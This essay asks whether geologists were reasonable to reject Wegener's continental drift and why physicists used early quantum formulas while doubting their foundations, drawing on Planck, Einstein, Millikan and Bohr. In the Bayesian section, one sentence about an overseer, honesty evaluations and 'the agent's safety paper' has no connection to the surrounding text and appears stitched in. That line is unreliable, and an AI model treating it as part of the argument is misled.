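In January 1912, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener told a meeting of geologists in Frankfurt that the continents had once formed a single landmass, which he later named Pangaea, and had since drifted apart. Most geologists rejected the idea for about fifty years, and then nearly all of them came to accept a version of it. Good reasoning from poor evidence can lead to a false conclusion, so whether their mistake was reasonable depends on what they knew in the 1920s and 1930s, when nobody could yet test drift decisively.

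### Wegener's evidence and the rival theories

Wegener took most of his evidence from other people's publications. Palaeontologists had found very similar fossils on continents now separated by oceans. Some animals found on both sides, such as earthworms and certain snails, could hardly have crossed the water. Geologists had found that rock layers and belts of folded mountains stop at one shore of the Atlantic and seem to resume on the other. The coasts of South America and Africa also fit together, as the mapmaker Abraham Ortelius had noted in 1596.

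As a meteorologist, Wegener was especially interested in ancient climates. About 300 million years ago, ice sheets left debris and scratched the rock in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia. A colder Earth could not explain this, because other regions were warm at the time. If the continents had always been where they are now, the ice would have covered much of the southern hemisphere and India, which lies north of the equator, without leaving any confirmed trace farther north. On Wegener's map, the icy regions lay together around the South Pole and were no larger than the ice sheets of the last ice age.

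Geologists had also identified glacial debris of about the same age near Boston, which Wegener's map placed in the tropics. Wegener suggested that something other than ice had produced it. A critic could fairly call this a rescue of his theory, of the kind Duhem showed is always possible. But geologists later found that the deposit was far older than they had thought, so it had never been evidence against the theory.

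Drift had two main rivals. Many European geologists believed that the Earth was cooling and shrinking, and that its surface wrinkled like the skin of a drying apple, as Oreskes explains in *Continental Drift*. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess popularized a version of this theory in which parts of the crust collapsed to form oceans and old sea floor became land. In his account, the fossils matched because a continent that once connected the southern lands had sunk. American geologists generally preferred permanentism, James Dwight Dana's view that the continents and oceans had kept their positions since early in the Earth's history.

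By the time most geologists heard of Wegener, there was strong evidence against the theory that the Earth was shrinking as it cooled. Physicists had discovered that radioactive elements heat rocks, so the Earth might not be cooling. Geologists mapping the Alps had found far more folding than any plausible shrinkage could produce. Gravity measurements supported isostasy, the idea that continents float on a denser layer beneath them, and a floating continent cannot sink to become ocean floor. Permanentism was compatible with isostasy but did not explain the fossils. Wegener could account for both isostasy and the fossils, because he proposed that the continents had once been joined and had moved apart, rather than that the land between them had sunk.

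### Forces that could move a continent

Wegener proposed that two forces moved the continents. One, which he called the flight from the poles, comes from the Earth's rotation and pushes them towards the equator. The other comes from the pull of the Sun and Moon and drags them westward. Both forces exist but are much too weak. Šešelja quotes the historian Homer Le Grand's estimate that moving the continents would have taken a force nearly a million times stronger.

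The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys also objected that earthquake waves travel through the Earth's interior as they would through a rigid solid, and he could not see how continents could move through such a material. Wegener answered that a material can be rigid under a sudden shock and still flow under a small, steady pressure over millions of years. Scandinavia had been rising slowly since the ice that weighed it down melted, so the rock beneath it must flow. This supported Wegener's answer, but it showed only that land could move up and down.

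In the late 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed a better mechanism. He argued that heat from radioactivity drives slow convection currents in the layer beneath the crust. Where a current rises under a continent and divides, it splits the continent and carries the pieces apart, so the continents do not have to push through the sea floor themselves. Holmes said the scheme still needed quantitative work and offered it only as a promising working hypothesis. Even Jeffreys admitted that it made drift physically possible, although he still thought drift very unlikely.

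Historians disagree about how much the missing mechanism mattered. Oreskes rejects the standard explanation that geologists dismissed drift because it lacked a mechanism. She points out that they debated several possible mechanisms and that many thought Holmes had found the right one, yet opposition in the United States did not weaken. Weber and Šešelja, quoted in Pellegrini's *About the Reaction to Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate* (2022), hold instead that scientists had a positive reason to oppose Wegener, because the accepted physics of the time made his theory implausible.

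Weber and Šešelja's explanation works well for the early 1920s and for Wegener's own version of drift. Jeffreys was right that the proposed forces were too weak, and later geologists agreed that continents do not plough through the sea floor. This refuted Wegener's account of how continents move, but they might still have moved in some other way. The explanation works less well for the years after Holmes's proposal. Opponents of drift also accepted vanished land bridges without a mechanism that could have sunk them. In the late 1960s, geologists accepted moving plates because they had good evidence of the motion, although they were still arguing about the forces behind it. A known cause would have made drift more probable, but geologists did not consistently require one.

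### The Greenland measurements

Wegener knew how to test his theory directly. If Greenland is moving away from Europe, surveyors who measure the longitude of the same place years apart should find that it has changed. He expected a movement of metres a year because he thought the two had separated during the last ice age, tens of millions of years later than they did. He compared the results of several expeditions and calculated that Greenland was moving west by about 20 metres a year, a thousand times the true rate of about two centimetres.

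The early expeditions calculated their longitudes from observations of the Moon, which were not nearly accurate enough to test for drift. In north-east Greenland, an error of one second of time shifts the calculated position by about 120 metres. Nor could anybody be sure that successive observers had stood on the same spot. In a letter that Salomon Calvi (1931) printed in *Epeirophorese*, the geodesist Ernst Kohlschütter warned that nothing final could yet be said about these longitudes.

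Better instruments did not immediately correct the mistake. *Wegener Theory*, a newspaper report from 1934, describes a very accurate measurement that a surveyor named Jelstrup made on Sabine Island in 1932. He compared it with one from 1870 and concluded that the island had moved 250 metres, or about four metres a year. This was still some two hundred times too fast, because any error in the 1870 measurement carried over into the comparison. Danish surveyors avoided this problem by using a first-class instrument for both of their measurements, which they took from the same pillar on the west coast in 1927 and 1936. They found practically no change.

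A geologist could rightly take the Danish result as evidence against Wegener's figure of 20 metres a year, but it was very weak evidence against drift in general. At the true rate, the pillar would have moved less than 20 centimetres in nine years, far too little for the surveyors to detect. Wegener's best-known attempt to prove drift directly therefore rested on a measurement error, even though the theory was true.

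### Why American geologists rejected drift

Opposition was strongest in the United States. European opinion was more divided, and in Germany it ranged from violent rejection to active acceptance, according to *The Reaction in Continental Europe to Wegener's Theory of Continental Drift*. Oreskes therefore looks for reasons that applied particularly to Americans and finds three.

American geologists valued the method of multiple working hypotheses, named by the Chicago geologist T. C. Chamberlin, in which an investigator keeps several explanations in mind and weighs the observations against each. Wegener appeared to have chosen his theory first and then collected support for it, and many Americans considered this bad science. But avoiding an early commitment to drift didn't require geologists to exclude it, and Šešelja argues that the method favours adding drift to the list of hypotheses. Chamberlin's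 son Rollin, also a geologist at Chicago, published eighteen objections to drift. The philosopher Ronald Giere, whom Fano and Macchia cite in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, thinks Rollin was more concerned with defending his father's theory of how the Earth formed than his father's method.

Many American scientists also thought drift conflicted with the version of isostasy they used. In the nineteenth century, John Henry Pratt had proposed that mountains stand high because the rock beneath them is less dense, while George Airy had proposed that they have deep roots, like icebergs. The American geodesists John Hayford and William Bowie used Pratt's model to predict the effects of isostasy across the United States very precisely. But if continents drifted, the pressure would thicken the crust in some places, as in Airy's model, so accepting drift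 seemed to mean giving up a model that worked.

This was the best of the three reasons, because it came from successful measurements. But as Fano and Macchia point out, the American data could fit Pratt's model and still be compatible with Airy's. The Dutch geophysicist Felix Vening Meinesz also measured gravity at sea and got results that conflicted with Pratt's model, and by the mid-1930s evidence from earthquakes had refuted the model. In 1936 Bowie himself wrote that Wegener's hypothesis should be looked into, but most of his colleagues did not do so.

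The remaining reason was uniformitarianism, the principle that the past should be explained by processes observable today. Geologists routinely inferred ancient climates from fossil animals, and drift made these inferences less secure, since a different arrangement of land and sea could have changed the climate at any given latitude. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould later separated two ideas within the principle. Geology needs the first, that the laws of nature do not change. Drift contradicted only the second, that conditions on Earth have always been much like today's, which is false.

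Most leading geologists also regarded Wegener as "a mere meteorologist and outsider", according to the United States Geological Survey. His background was a reason to check his use of the geological literature, but a poor reason to dismiss the fossil and rock evidence, which specialists had described.

Historians usually say that a 1926 symposium of petroleum geologists in New York turned American opinion against drift, and many think its papers justified the rejection. Newman (1995), in *American Intransigence*, disputes both claims. He argues that Americans had discussed drift extensively before 1926, and that the meeting mattered much less than a 1928 volume that purported to contain its papers. He attributes the final rejection to a few powerful geologists, and says that Bailey Willis and Charles Schuchert completed it with a pair of coordinated articles in 1932.

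Willis and Schuchert proposed that narrow strips of land, like the Isthmus of Panama, had from time to time joined the continents and then sunk. Oreskes notes that the only evidence for these strips was the fossils they were meant to explain, yet geologists widely accepted them. If Newman's chronology is right, this counts heavily against the American rejection. By 1932 Holmes had published his mechanism for drift, and Americans settled the matter by accepting a proposal that had less support than drift.

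### Was drift worth pursuing?

Scholars generally agree that geologists were right not to accept Wegener's theory when he first published it. It is less clear that they were right to refuse to work on it. In a joint study, Šešelja and the philosopher Erik Weber argue that a theory deserves pursuit if it meets four conditions. It must explain something that the field considers important. It must be at least as unified as its main rival and as well connected with established theories in other fields, or its supporters must have a way to make up the difference. They must also have a research programme for dealing with its major problems. Over time, the theory must explain more or the programme must improve.

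Drift did well on all of these. It explained the fossils, the rocks and the traces of ice with a single hypothesis, while rival theories required sunken land or left some facts unexplained. It was compatible with isostasy, and Holmes connected it with radioactivity, which had undermined the theory of a shrinking Earth. Nobody had proved that Holmes's currents existed, but he had said what investigators would need to work out.

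The best example of the theory's growth is a field test. The American geologist Frederick Wright realised that drift predicted detailed similarities between South America and South Africa, and that nobody had studied both to check. In 1923 the Carnegie Institution of Washington paid for Alexander du Toit, a leading expert on South African geology, to examine the South American side. He found that some formations resembled their counterparts across the ocean more than they resembled much closer rocks on their own continent. He concluded that the two coasts had once been no more than 400 to 800 kilometres apart. This was close to a successful novel prediction, but general similarities between the continents had inspired the theory, and du Toit knew which result would favour it.

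Many of drift's supporters asked other geologists only to pursue the theory. Holmes called it a working hypothesis, and the American geologist Chester Longwell wanted to test it fairly alongside other hypotheses. A colleague who thought the theory unproven could have agreed with both. But Schuchert was still calling it "the Wegener sliding circus" in 1931, and in 1944 Willis called it a fairy tale in the title of an article.

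Šešelja concludes that it was irrational to dismiss drift as unworthy of pursuit. Her case is convincing, especially because some of the work required few resources. One expedition to South America could test a claim that would change the whole of geology. However, her conditions are lenient enough that, as she allows, permanentism and the shrinking Earth may also have deserved pursuit. Meeting them therefore justifies investigating a theory without showing that it is more likely to be true than its rivals.

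Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, objects to explaining the episode by the merits of the theories. He describes a centuries-old conflict between two styles of thought. Fixists expect the Earth's main features to stay as they are, and mobilists expect them to change. Each group has its own standards for an acceptable theory, so new evidence mostly strengthens what people already believe. He adds in his 2022 reply that a philosopher who judges one theory better decades later has not shown why scientists chose it.

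He is right that the better theory does not win automatically. But he asks what caused geologists' beliefs, whereas Šešelja asks whether geologists had good reasons for them. Someone can inherit a prejudice against moving continents and also have a sound argument from physics. His two styles are also very broad. He associates fixism with creationism and mobilism with evolution, yet one of drift's most influential opponents in the 1940s was George Gaylord Simpson, a founder of modern evolutionary biology.

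### How probable was drift in the 1930s?

Fano and Macchia try to settle the question with Bayes' rule. They give drift a prior probability of 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19. They first chose 0.1 because the theory was so speculative, and then halved it to allow for uniformitarianism and for a general human bias towards a static world. For each piece of evidence available in the early 1930s, they estimate how probable it would be if drift were true and if it were false:

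| Evidence | Probability if drift is true | Probability if drift is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient climates | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Fossils | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Matching rocks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Fit of the coastlines | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| No direct evidence of movement | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/9 |
| Success of Pratt's isostasy | 0.4 | 0.9 | 4/9 |

The coastlines count for less because their fit might be a coincidence. Multiplying the prior odds by all six ratios gives

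1/19 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 2.25 × 1/9 × 4/9 = 81/19

Odds of 81 to 19 correspond to a probability of 0.81. Fano and Macchia conclude that rejecting drift in the 1930s was not rational, and that geologists should at least have pursued it. To avoid overstating their case, they left out the origin of mountains, which they thought drift might also explain better.

The multiplication is legitimate only if the pieces of evidence are independent both when drift is assumed to be false and when it is assumed to be true. For example, a geologist who assumes that drift is false should not think the rocks more likely to match after learning that the fossils do, and the same must hold if she assumes that drift is true. Fano and Macchia state a version of this test for the case where drift is false, but they admit that their lines of evidence are "not completely independent".

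The fossils, rocks and climates were probably correlated evidence, meaning evidence that can all fail together because it shares an assumption, method or source. A sunken continent that once joined Africa to South America would explain the matching fossils and could explain the matching rocks too. Geologists also inferred ancient climates partly from fossils and distinctive types of rock, so an error in identifying or dating a set of beds could affect all three.

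The result depends almost entirely on how one treats this correlation. The ratios for the coastlines, the lack of measured movement and Pratt's isostasy multiply to exactly 1/9, so they cancel one of the three nines. Counting the fossils, rocks and climates as fewer than three independent lines has the following effect:

| Number of independent lines | Combined ratio for all the evidence | Probability of drift |
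|---|---|---|
| Three | 81 | 0.81 |
| Two | 9 | 0.32 |
| One | 1 | 0.05 |

If the fossils, rocks and climates count as one line of evidence, all the evidence together leaves drift just as improbable as it was at the start. That is probably too harsh. A sunken continent would not explain ice sheets in India, so it seems closer to the truth to count the climates as a second line, separate from the fossils and rocks. Counting all three separately would overstate the evidence, and an overseer would make the same mistake by giving separate likelihood ratios to the training results, the honesty evaluations and the probes in the agent's safety paper.

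The ratios are also uncertain, because Fano and Macchia chose them long after geologists had accepted that continents move. A geologist in 1932 who believed in Willis and Schuchert's strips of land would have given the fossils a probability higher than 0.1 without drift. If she had put it at 0.45, the ratio for fossils would fall from 9 to 2 and the final probability of drift from 0.81 to 0.49, even with three independent lines of evidence. Other corrections favour drift. Fano and Macchia treat the lack of measured movement as strong evidence against it, but surveyors could not have detected movement of a few centimetres a year. If that ratio were 1 instead of 1/9, the final probability would rise from 0.81 to 0.97.

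The defensible answers vary so widely that the calculation does not show geologists were irrational to withhold acceptance. It better supports Fano and Macchia's weaker conclusion. Even a probability of 0.05 is enough to justify some research on a theory that would change so much if it were true.

### Rock magnetism and the striped sea floor

New evidence came in the 1950s from physicists who studied the magnetism of rocks. When lava cools, its iron minerals take on the direction of the Earth's magnetic field and can keep it for hundreds of millions of years. Some sediments also record the field. Since the field is horizontal at the equator and vertical at the poles, the angle at which a rock's magnetism dips shows the latitude where the rock formed:

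tan(dip) = 2 × tan(latitude)

A rock with a dip of 49 degrees, for example, formed at a latitude of about 30 degrees, wherever it is now.

Keith Runcorn's group at Cambridge used British rocks of different ages to trace the apparent path of the magnetic pole over time. The path showed that either the pole or Britain had moved, but not which. *Polar wandering and continental drift* describes how they tried to find out by measuring rocks in the Grand Canyon. Every continent should record the same path if only the pole had moved, but different paths if the continents had moved relative to each other.

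The paths did differ. In 1957 Philip Dubois published a comparison of the paths for Europe and North America, which were about as far apart as drift would predict. By the end of the 1950s data from India and Australia also pointed to moving continents. Frankel, who wrote a four-volume history of the controversy, says the paths showed that the continents had moved relative to one another roughly as Wegener had proposed. Apart from the dating of the rocks, this evidence had little in common with Wegener's, so it was especially valuable to anyone who thought his fossils, rocks and climates were really one line of evidence. On Fano and Macchia's figures, such a person would still have given drift a probability of 0.05, and two new independent lines of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, would have been enough to raise it to 0.81.

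Many geologists remained unconvinced, with some reason. In *The Zebra Pattern*, the Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley recalls finding during his doctoral work that banging some samples on a table could change their magnetic direction by as much as 90 degrees. Researchers learned to remove such unstable magnetism before measuring, but the results for older rocks remained confused. Ted Irving, who used magnetism to test Wegener's theory, had his thesis rejected, according to an interview in EARTH Magazine's *Down to Earth With*.

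The decisive evidence came from the sea floor. In 1961 Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff published a magnetic map of part of the north-east Pacific. It showed long parallel stripes where the field was alternately slightly stronger and slightly weaker than average. Mason and Raff admitted that they could not explain the stripes. Around the same time, the American geologists Harry Hess and Robert Dietz revived an idea close to Holmes's. They proposed that hot rock rises at ridges in the middle of the oceans, forms new sea floor and spreads out on both sides, carrying the continents with it.

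Some researchers believed that the Earth's magnetic field had reversed many times, with north and south changing places. Morley reasoned that if new sea floor forms continuously at a ridge while the field keeps reversing, the floor will record the reversals as stripes. He estimated that the field reversed about every half a million years and that a pair of stripes was about 35 kilometres wide. The floor would then take a million years to move 35 kilometres, or 3.5 centimetres a year. He warned that this was only a rough figure, but it is within the range geologists accept today.

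Morley sent a short paper to *Nature* in February 1963, and the journal replied two months later that it had no room. He then tried the *Journal of Geophysical Research*, which kept the paper until late August and then rejected it. The anonymous referee found the idea interesting but thought it better suited to discussion "over martinis" than to publication. In *Early Work Leading to the Explanation of the Banded Geomagnetic Imprinting* (Morley, 1986), he remembered the referee mentioning a cocktail party. The Government of Canada's *Seafloor Spreading (1963)* says that both journals found the idea too speculative. On 7 September, *Nature* published essentially the same explanation by Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge.

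A referee might understandably hesitate over Morley's explanation. It assumed drifting continents, a spreading sea floor and a reversing magnetic field, all of which were in dispute, and three doubtful assumptions are less likely to be true together than any one alone. Morley thought the stripes were evidence for all three, because nothing else explained them well. The referee's doubts could justify not believing the explanation, but publishing the paper would only have helped others test it.

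Vine and Matthews's explanation was not well received at first either, but it led to precise predictions. The stripes on one side of a ridge should mirror those on the other, and their widths should follow the sequence of reversals that geologists had dated in lavas on land. The United States Navy had paid for large surveys of the sea floor since the Second World War, so there was plenty of data to check these predictions against. By 1966 American and British scientists had confirmed the hypothesis. In the next two years Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker, and independently Jason Morgan, showed that the movements could be described as those of rigid plates turning on a sphere. This became the theory of plate tectonics.

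Jeffreys was still arguing against drift in 1970, and in 1972 Paul Wesson published a list of 74 objections. But in surveys of American geologists that Pellegrini cites, acceptance rose from 22 per cent before 1961 to about 87 per cent by 1977. Pellegrini stresses that recent converts knew the new literature no better than the remaining opponents did, and he takes this as a sign that evidence alone did not change people's minds. The same surveys showed that the geologists who knew the new evidence well had accepted drift before 1970. The most likely explanation is that the evidence persuaded the people who studied it, and that many of the others then trusted their judgment.

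## Why did physicists use early quantum theory while doubting it?

One of the values of Avogadro's number on Perrin's list came from the radiation of hot bodies. It rested on a formula that Max Planck had published in 1900, although nobody, including Planck, could satisfactorily explain why it should be true. Physicists treated most of early quantum theory this way until 1925. They trusted its formulas most, its mechanisms (the accounts of what light and atoms do) less, and its foundations (the principles that should explain why the mechanisms work) least.

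### Planck's formula

A closed furnace fills with radiation whose colours depend only on the temperature. Planck's formula gives the energy at each frequency ν and absolute temperature T:

energy per unit volume and frequency = (8πν² / c³) × hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

Here c is the speed of light, k is the gas constant divided by Avogadro's number, and h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The first factor counts the independent ways in which light of that frequency can vibrate in the furnace. The rest is the average energy of each vibration. Classical physics, the mechanics and electromagnetism of the nineteenth century, gives every vibration the same average energy, kT. Since there is no highest frequency, the furnace would contain infinite energy. In Planck's formula, the average energy falls steeply at high frequencies, so the total is finite. At 1,500 K, infrared vibrations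 with a wavelength of a tenth of a millimetre have 95 per cent of the classical energy, but blue ones have about a hundred-millionth.

Planck's formula fitted all the measurements, and the fit gave 6.17 × 10²³ for Avogadro's number. As Straumann (2005) explains in *Einstein's Contributions to Quantum Theory*, Einstein recovered the same number in 1905 from long wavelengths alone, where classical physics and the formula agree. The number therefore depended little on how Planck had derived the formula, and Perrin could use it without judging the derivation.

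That was fortunate, because the derivation was obscure. Planck imagined that the furnace walls contained tiny electric oscillators. To count the ways of sharing energy among them, he divided their total energy into equal elements of size hν. Physicists would normally let such elements shrink to zero at the end of the calculation, but Planck had to keep them to get his formula. Straumann stresses that Planck meant the elements as a counting device and did not propose that a single oscillator could hold only whole numbers of them. Planck also connected the oscillators to the radiation using classical electrodynamics, in which oscillators gain and lose energy continuously. He later called the whole step an "act of desperation". So although physicists in 1900 had excellent grounds for using the formula, they had very little reason to believe that energy really comes in lumps.

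### Light quanta and interference

Einstein gave a better reason in 1905. Suppose a gas of N independent molecules fills a box. The probability that all of them are in the left half at a given moment is (1/2)^N. Einstein used the measured spectrum of radiation at high frequencies to calculate the same probability for radiation of one frequency, and got (1/2)^(E/hν), where E is the total energy. The radiation therefore behaves as if it consisted of E/hν independent parts, each with energy hν. He called these parts light quanta, and physicists now call them photons.

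Up to this point Einstein had only analysed known facts about radiation. His bold step was to suggest that matter also emits and absorbs light in whole quanta. He applied this to the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If each electron takes up one quantum and uses an energy P to escape, then

maximum energy of an electron = hν − P

Einstein's light-quantum hypothesis predicted that brighter light would release more electrons but not faster ones, which physicists already knew. It also predicted that the electrons' energy would rise in a straight line with the light's frequency. Nobody had measured that relation, so this prediction was new.

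Most physicists thought that interference ruled out light quanta. If an experimenter splits a beam of light, sends the halves along different paths and brings them together again, bright and dark fringes appear where the waves reinforce or cancel each other. *Still Shrouded in Mystery* (Campos, 2004) describes how the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz put numbers to this objection in 1909. Fringes still appeared when one path was two million wavelengths longer than the other, so a quantum would have to be about a metre long. The sharp images formed by the largest telescope, whose mirror was 150 centimetres across, implied that a quantum would also be about a metre wide. It was hard to see how anything that size could be indivisible and give all its energy to one electron.

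Einstein had already reached a similar conclusion by calculating how much the radiation energy in a small volume V fluctuates. For a narrow band of frequencies Δν, Planck's formula implies

mean square fluctuation = (hνρ + c³ρ² / 8πν²) × V × Δν

where ρ is the energy density that the formula gives. Independent particles would produce the first term alone, and interfering waves the second alone. In the furnace at 1,500 K, the particle term is nearly two billion times larger than the wave term for blue light, but ten times smaller for the infrared light. Neither picture could account for both. In May 1909 Einstein told Lorentz that he did not think of light as made of small, independent quanta.

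Lorentz's objection was therefore a good reason to reject light quanta as little projectiles, but it did not support the view that the wave theory was complete. The correct theory, which no one had yet conceived, combined features of both. Einstein predicted in 1909 that the next stage of physics would bring such a theory, and Paul Dirac produced it almost twenty years later.

Planck preferred a compromise, in which light might travel as a continuous wave even if atoms could absorb or emit only fixed amounts. In a July 1907 letter quoted in *Light Quanta and Molecules*, he wrote that the quantum was significant in the absorption and emission of light, not in empty space. Einstein himself illustrated the gap in the evidence by pointing out that shops always selling beer in pint bottles doesn't show that beer consists of indivisible pints.

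In 1913 Planck and three colleagues nominated Einstein for the Prussian Academy of Sciences, praising his contributions to nearly every great problem of modern physics. They asked the academy not to hold it against him that he might sometimes have "missed the target in his speculations", and gave light quanta as their example. They wrote that nobody can introduce really new ideas without sometimes taking a risk. Although they misjudged light quanta, they did not let their doubts about one hypothesis lower their opinion of Einstein's other work.

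### Millikan's test

The American physicist Robert Millikan spent about ten years on the photoelectric effect. Earlier experimenters had obtained values of Planck's constant, h, between 3.55 and 5.85 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, compared with Planck's own value of 6.55 × 10⁻³⁴. Two German critics argued that the measurements did not establish a straight-line relationship between the frequency of the light and the energy of the electrons. Films on the metal surfaces and a narrow range of wavelengths had made these results unreliable.

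Millikan (1916), in *A Direct Photoelectric Determination of Planck's "h"*, describes an apparatus he compared to a machine shop in a vacuum. A wheel inside a glass tube carried blocks of sodium, potassium and lithium. Electromagnets outside the tube turned the wheel and worked a knife that shaved each block to expose a clean surface. Millikan lit the surface with one wavelength at a time and raised an opposing voltage until it stopped even the fastest electrons. The stopping voltages for sodium and lithium, plotted against frequency, lay on straight lines whose slope gave h as 6.57 × 10⁻³⁴, with an uncertainty of about half a per cent. Einstein's equation also predicted the voltage between two different metals in contact. For sodium and his copper oxide collector, Millikan calculated 2.54 volts and measured 2.51.

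Robert Millikan tested five consequences of Einstein's photoelectric equation, and all of them held. Yet he called the theory that had led Einstein to the equation "wholly untenable", because it could not explain interference and because a quantum that stays concentrated in a small region as it travels contradicts the idea of an electromagnetic wave. He also believed, wrongly, that Einstein had given up the theory.

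Millikan knew that ordinary waves could not explain his results either. If light were an ordinary wave, a candle three metres away would need at least 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours, to deliver enough energy to an area the size of an atom to eject an electron, but electrons leave the metal as soon as the light comes on. He therefore proposed that metals contain a few oscillators of every frequency, which store energy without radiating it until they reach hν and eject an electron. He admitted that nobody had yet shown this to be compatible with Planck's formula.

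He was right to rely on the equation and to doubt small, independent quanta, which even Einstein no longer defended in their simplest form. He also accepted that matter releases the energy it absorbs from light in sudden steps, which was what the experiments most directly supported. But his own mechanism had no more evidence behind it than Einstein's, and it had not predicted anything. The Nobel committee made a similar distinction between the equation and its explanation. *The conception of photons* (2017) points out that the committee awarded Einstein the 1921 physics prize for discovering the law of the photoelectric effect, not for his explanation of it.

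### Bohr's atom

By 1911 Ernest Rutherford had concluded that an atom has a tiny, heavy, positively charged nucleus. According to classical electrodynamics, an electron orbiting that nucleus would radiate, because it is constantly accelerating. It would lose energy and spiral inwards, giving out a continuous range of colours. But atoms are stable, and hydrogen gives out light only at sharply defined frequencies.

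In 1913 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had worked with Rutherford in Manchester, simply assumed that the classical theory fails inside atoms. His electron could move only in certain orbits, called stationary states, in which it did not radiate. It gave out light when it jumped from one orbit to another, with a frequency equal to the energy it lost divided by h. Bohr still used ordinary mechanics to calculate the orbits themselves. For a jump from orbit number n₁ to orbit number n₂ in hydrogen, he found

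frequency = (2π²me⁴ / h³) × (1/n₂² − 1/n₁²)

where m and e are the electron's mass and charge, with e in electrostatic units. A jump from the third orbit to the second, for example, gives hydrogen's red line at 656 nanometres.

Johann Balmer had found the pattern for jumps to the second orbit in 1885, by fitting numbers to the spectrum. Bohr later said he had learned of Balmer's formula only when his theory was well advanced, and *Early Atomic Models* (Baily, 2012) cites a letter of January 1913 in which he said he was not dealing with spectral frequencies at all. But he knew the formula when he completed the theory, so the pattern is not clearly a novel prediction. The constant in front is better evidence, because Bohr calculated it from values of m, e and h that came from other experiments. He obtained 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second, compared with 3.29 × 10¹⁵ from the spectrum, and the uncertainty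 in the three constants could account for the difference.

The assumptions themselves had no such support. Rutherford read the manuscript in March 1913 and asked what sets the frequency of the light an electron gives out when it starts to jump, since that frequency seemed to depend on an orbit the electron had not yet reached. Bohr could not answer. His best argument for the theory's consistency was that for very large orbits, the light from a jump between neighbouring orbits has almost exactly the frequency of the electron's revolution, as classical electrodynamics requires. This showed that the theory agreed with classical physics where classical physics was known to work, but it did not explain why an electron in a small orbit does not radiate.

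### Fowler's objection and the moving nucleus

In the 1890s the astronomer Edward Pickering found a series of lines in the light of the star ζ Puppis. They fitted Balmer's formula if one allowed half-integers as well as whole numbers, so astronomers attributed them to an unusual state of hydrogen. In 1912 Alfred Fowler, a London spectroscopist, produced some of these lines and several others, including a strong one at 468.6 nanometres, in a tube containing both hydrogen and helium. He too attributed them to hydrogen.

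If Fowler was right, Bohr's formula was wrong, because it had no place for half-integers. Bohr proposed that the light came from ionised helium, a helium atom that has lost one of its two electrons. The helium nucleus has twice the charge of hydrogen's, so e⁴ in the formula becomes e² × (2e)², and every frequency is four times as high. For jumps that end in the fourth orbit, the formula then contains

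4 × (1/4² − 1/n²) = 1/2² − 1/(n/2)²

which is Balmer's formula with n/2 in place of a whole number. Odd values of n give the half-integers. The 468.6 line comes from a jump from the fourth orbit to the third.

Evan Evans, a colleague of Rutherford's in Manchester, soon found this line in helium that contained no hydrogen. Fowler was not convinced. He pointed out in *Nature* in September 1913 that the measured wavelengths required a factor of 4.0016 rather than exactly 4. The difference is only about 0.2 nanometres at the 468.6 line, but spectroscopists could measure wavelengths much more accurately than that.

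Bohr replied in October. He had treated the nucleus as fixed, which would be correct only if it were infinitely heavy. In fact the nucleus and the electron both circle their common centre of mass. To allow for this, one replaces the electron's mass m in the formula with

mM / (m + M) = m / (1 + m/M)

where M is the mass of the nucleus. In modern figures, a hydrogen nucleus is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron and a helium nucleus 7,294 times. The helium nucleus moves less, so the correction lowers its frequencies less, and the ratio becomes

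4 × (1 + 1/1,836) / (1 + 1/7,294) = 4 × 1.000545 / 1.000137 = 4.00163

Fowler accepted the result. Pickering's 1897 wavelengths would have given a ratio of about 4.0010, so the agreement could be seen only because Fowler's measurements were better.

Bohr had saved his hypothesis by changing another assumption, as the astronomers who proposed the planet Vulcan had done. They could choose Vulcan's mass and orbit to fit the anomaly, but Bohr could not adjust his correction, because ordinary mechanics already required the nucleus to move and physicists had measured the masses in other experiments. If Fowler had measured a ratio of 4.003, the correction would have left about half of the discrepancy unexplained.

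The theory also predicted that ionised helium would have lines very close to the ordinary hydrogen lines, including one about a quarter of a nanometre from the red line. Evans wrote that their absence would prove the theory wrong, and by the end of 1914 he had found them. Before that, in September 1913, Einstein heard that the disputed lines came from helium and said that the theory must be right, according to a letter from the chemist George von Hevesy.

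Fowler drew a narrower conclusion, saying in an April 1914 lecture that the lines could be assigned to helium independently of Bohr's theory (Kragh 2010, *The Early Reception of Bohr's Atomic Theory (1913-1915)*). He was right that chemistry alone could identify the gas, but only Bohr's formula had predicted the ratio. By the end of 1914 physicists were justified in believing that the formula held for any atom with one electron, though they still could not explain why the electron kept to its orbits.

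### The reception in Britain and Germany

James Jeans, a leading British theorist, introduced Bohr's work to a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in September 1913. He found the explanation of the spectrum convincing, but said the only justification so far for its assumptions was "the very weighty one of success".

Other British physicists took the parts of the theory they could use. Kragh found very few, if any, who accepted all of it. Henry Moseley, whose measurements of X-ray spectra strongly supported Bohr, told him that the theory would deserve much of the credit for an eventual understanding of the atom "even if wrong in detail". In his main paper of 1914, Moseley argued that each element has a whole atomic number. He deliberately based this on the spectra without any theory of atomic structure, so the atomic numbers would have survived if Bohr's atom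 had failed.

The critics had reasonable points. J. J. Thomson, the discoverer of the electron, did not comment on the theory in print until 1919, when he wrote that many people found its arithmetic more satisfactory than its physics. Frederick Lindemann argued that there were many ways to reach equivalent results, some without quantum theory. If so, Bohr's success was weaker evidence than it looked. But Lindemann's method compared the units of physical quantities, which cannot determine a pure number such as the 2π² in Bohr's constant, so his objection did little to weaken the evidence from the hydrogen spectrum. John Nicholson, who had a rival quantum theory of the atom, said in October 1913 that the real test would be the spectrum of ordinary helium, which has two electrons.

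Early results suggested that he was right to ask about larger systems. Bohr had calculated that splitting hydrogen molecules into atoms takes about 60 kilocalories per mole. The American chemist Irving Langmuir first measured about 130, then revised this to 78, but after more precise experiments he concluded that he could not reconcile his results with Bohr's figure.

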